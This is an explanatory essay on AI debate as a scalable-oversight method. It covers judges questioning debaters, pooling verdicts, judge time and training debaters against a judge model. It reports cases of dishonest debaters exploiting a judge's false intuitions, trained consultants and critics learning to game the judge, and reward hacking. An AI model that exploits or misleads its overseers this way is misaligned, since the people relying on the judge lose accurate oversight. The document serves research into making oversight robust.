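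A static transcript can serve many readers, but an interactive one follows a single judge's doubts. In the lighthouse example, a judge who asks about the second bowl gets an answer about the bowl. A second reader who wonders whether the captain is lying gets no answer, and the debaters have used part of their word limit on the first judge's question. Researchers can also compare judge models without running new debates by giving each one the same static transcripts. If they did this with interactive transcripts, they would be testing how well each new model reads answers to another judge's questions.

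In Khan and colleagues' human trial, every judge read a separate transcript even in the static conditions, where several judges could have read the same one.

### Several judges on one question

Each question in the main trial had between four and eight judgments under each protocol, which let Khan and colleagues test what happens when judges pool their verdicts. They tried a plain majority, taking the single most confident verdict, and two kinds of vote that gave confident judges more weight. Every method raised accuracy in every protocol, and the weighted votes did best. In debates, they raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. (With 47 questions, each question is worth about two points, so 98% means getting all but one right.)

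Simple arithmetic predicts a gain of this size. If three judges are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 ≈ 0.96

The formula fails if the judges tend to be wrong about the same debates. Suppose that some debates mislead every judge, and that the judges' mistakes on the other debates are independent. The table shows how accurate a majority would be if each judge alone were still right 88% of the time.

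| Share of a judge's errors that every judge makes | Three judges (%) | Five judges (%) | Any number of judges, at most (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.0 | 98.6 | 100 |
| A quarter | 94.6 | 96.3 | 97 |
| Half | 92.9 | 93.8 | 94 |
| Two thirds | 91.5 | 91.9 | 92 |
| All | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88 |

The pooled result is close to the one in the top row. But the judges whose verdicts Khan and colleagues pooled had read different transcripts, so pooling could correct for a debater's bad luck as well as a judge's mistake. An honest debater that missed the decisive quote in one transcript might have found it in another. Khan and colleagues leave open which kind of correction mattered more.

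If a useful quote is missing from a transcript, every reader of that transcript lacks it. Poor quotes from the honest side contributed to two thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates. If all of those debates misled every reader, three readers of the same transcript would reach only about 91.5% accuracy. That assumption is pessimistic, because some readers see through a weak case, but it shows that having many people read one transcript helps less than the 95% to 98% suggests.

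A test with a model judge supports the same conclusion. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points and errors fell by 19%, which implies that a single verdict was wrong about 21% of the time. More than three votes brought no further improvement. A majority of three independent judges with that error rate would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. Repeated verdicts from one model share its blind spots, so different people would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

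In consultancy, the same voting lowered the model judge's accuracy by up to half a point, probably because a judge that trusts the consultant too much does so on every reading. It helps more to add a consultant arguing for the other answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) averaged a judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% without any questions or any contact between the two consultants.

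### What the same hours buy

Suppose that reading and judging a debate takes nine minutes and that questioning the debaters makes it twelve, with half of the extra time spent waiting and half writing. The nine minutes come from the trial average, while the time for writing is a guess. Thirty hours of judging would then buy one of the following:

| How the judges spend 30 hours | Debates decided | Accuracy (%) |
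| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader per debate | 200 | 88 |
| One questioning judge per debate | 150 | 88 |
| Three readers per debate, independent errors | 67 | 96 |
| Three readers per debate, half of errors shared | 67 | 93 |

The second row uses the trial's result that questions left accuracy unchanged. On that result, questions reduce the number of verdicts by a quarter and bring no benefit. Using three readers instead of one reduces the number of verdicts by two thirds, but it also cuts the error rate by between two fifths and two thirds. Single readers are better for someone who needs many labels and can tolerate some wrong ones, while someone who needs to avoid mistakes is better off with more readers.

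Questioning compares less badly with adding readers if both take the same extra time. Three more minutes per debate would be enough for two extra readers on one debate in six. They would help most on debates where the first reader was less than 75% confident. Readers of static debates judged these correctly about 77% of the time. A majority of three independent judges would raise that to 87%, and overall accuracy would rise by about 1.6 points. Questions would have to improve accuracy by more than that to be worth the judge's time. The trial doesn't rule this out, because it could have missed a benefit of nearly 6 points. Judge time is therefore a weak reason to give up questions. A stronger reason is that questioning requires new arguments from the debaters every time, at least while those arguments are expensive to generate.

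Pooled verdicts were also more accurate when judges could question the debaters, but each extra judge in those conditions needs a new debate.

### What a talking judge gives away

A judge who posts a credence after every round tells the debaters how well each argument worked. A dishonest debater can then try different arguments and continue with whichever ones raise the judge's credence in their answer. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest side had appealed to a false intuition the judge held in 29% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, and in 24% of those in consultancies. They don't record how the debaters learned of the intuition, but the debaters could read the thoughts and probabilities the judge wrote down.

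Judges reveal their emotions as well as their credences. One piece of advice from the feedback sessions in New York was to hide frustration. Consultants had learned to act cooperative when the judge became suspicious, and a falling credence shows them when to do so.

Hiding the credence from the debaters would remove this signal for the honest side too. The pilots with a silent judge had gone badly, partly because debaters couldn't tell which points they had already won. As a compromise, Khan and colleagues let judges write comments between rounds but give probabilities only at the end. An experiment could measure which side benefits more from seeing the credence by recording it in every debate and showing it to the debaters in only half.

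The risk grows once debates answer real users' questions. In the New York experiments, the judge only had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A user's question may be ambiguous, and the right reading depends on the user's situation and goals. Michael and colleagues expect debaters would have to learn these from a profile, from hints, or by asking. They warn that a debater could then persuade the judge to commit to a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

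Timing leaks information to the judge, because the liar often takes longer to write. The New York remedy was to show the judge both replies at once. The debaters took turns after their opening statements, so the judge had to wait for each in turn. This remedy doesn't work in consultancy, where there is no second reply, but a platform could release every answer after a fixed delay. A static transcript avoids the problem because the reader never sees how long anything took to write.

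### Questions during training

Questioning takes much more work when a developer uses debate to train a model and not only to check its answers. In RLHF, a model produces one output and a reward model scores it. Michael and colleagues note that training on their kind of debate would replace this with a conversation of several turns, in which a judge model has to ask questions, update its credence and decide when to stop. People can't fill that role at scale. Elasky and colleagues describe human labels as expensive and often collected offline, meaning before or apart from training. Developers can't collect answers to a judge's questions offline, because the debaters giving those answers change during training.

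Arnesen and colleagues avoided the problem by training debaters without questions from the judge. Their debaters, copies of a small Llama 3 model, argued about QuALITY stories for two turns each, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns produced four complete debates, and the judge's final confidence in each showed which speeches had worked better. With 1,252 questions argued from both sides, one iteration of training required about 10,000 verdicts. At the pace of the human trial, those verdicts would have taken people more than 1,500 hours and cost about $54,000. The researchers ran two iterations.

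A judge who asks one question between the turns would add two questions to every four verdicts. That is practical, but open-ended debates are not, because every extra turn doubles the number of branches. If the judge let a debate run to four turns, this method would need up to 16 verdicts and 14 rounds of questions per debate. A developer would have to branch less often, or train a second model to predict the outcome from a partial transcript, which Michael and colleagues suggest as a way to reward each turn. The questions also add noise to the reward, because if the judge asks a harder question in one branch than in the other, the debater gets credit or blame for that question as well as for its own speech.

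The other danger is that debaters learn the judge's habits instead of learning to argue well. This happened to the consultants, who argue without an opponent, that Arnesen and colleagues trained. They convinced their judge more often as training went on, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end, 98% of the text they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. The researchers then had a different model, GPT-4o, judge the same consultants. Across versions of the consultant, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters. Training the debaters also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. An opponent makes tricks less effective, because the judge sees them next to a better argument.

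An opponent doesn't always stop a debater from exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, with feedback from an AI judge, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. The paper contrasts this result with another 2026 experiment, on mathematical reasoning, in which the trained model's answers improved but its critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious criticisms.

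A judge that can ask questions and end the debate has more habits for debaters to exploit. A debater might learn which remarks draw a harmless question and use up the opponent's space, or which claims make the judge confident enough that it usually ends the debate. Questions could also help, since a judge could have asked the repetitive consultants for a new quote. None of these experiments tested a questioning judge during training, so we don't know whether questioning helps more than it hurts.

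Michael and colleagues propose to keep checking the judge model against human judgments as the debaters improve. If the judge only reads, people can do this by judging stored transcripts themselves. Checking whether a questioning judge asked the right question is harder, because the stored transcript doesn't contain the answer to a question the judge should have asked but didn't. Someone has to put that question to the debaters and rerun the rest of the debate.
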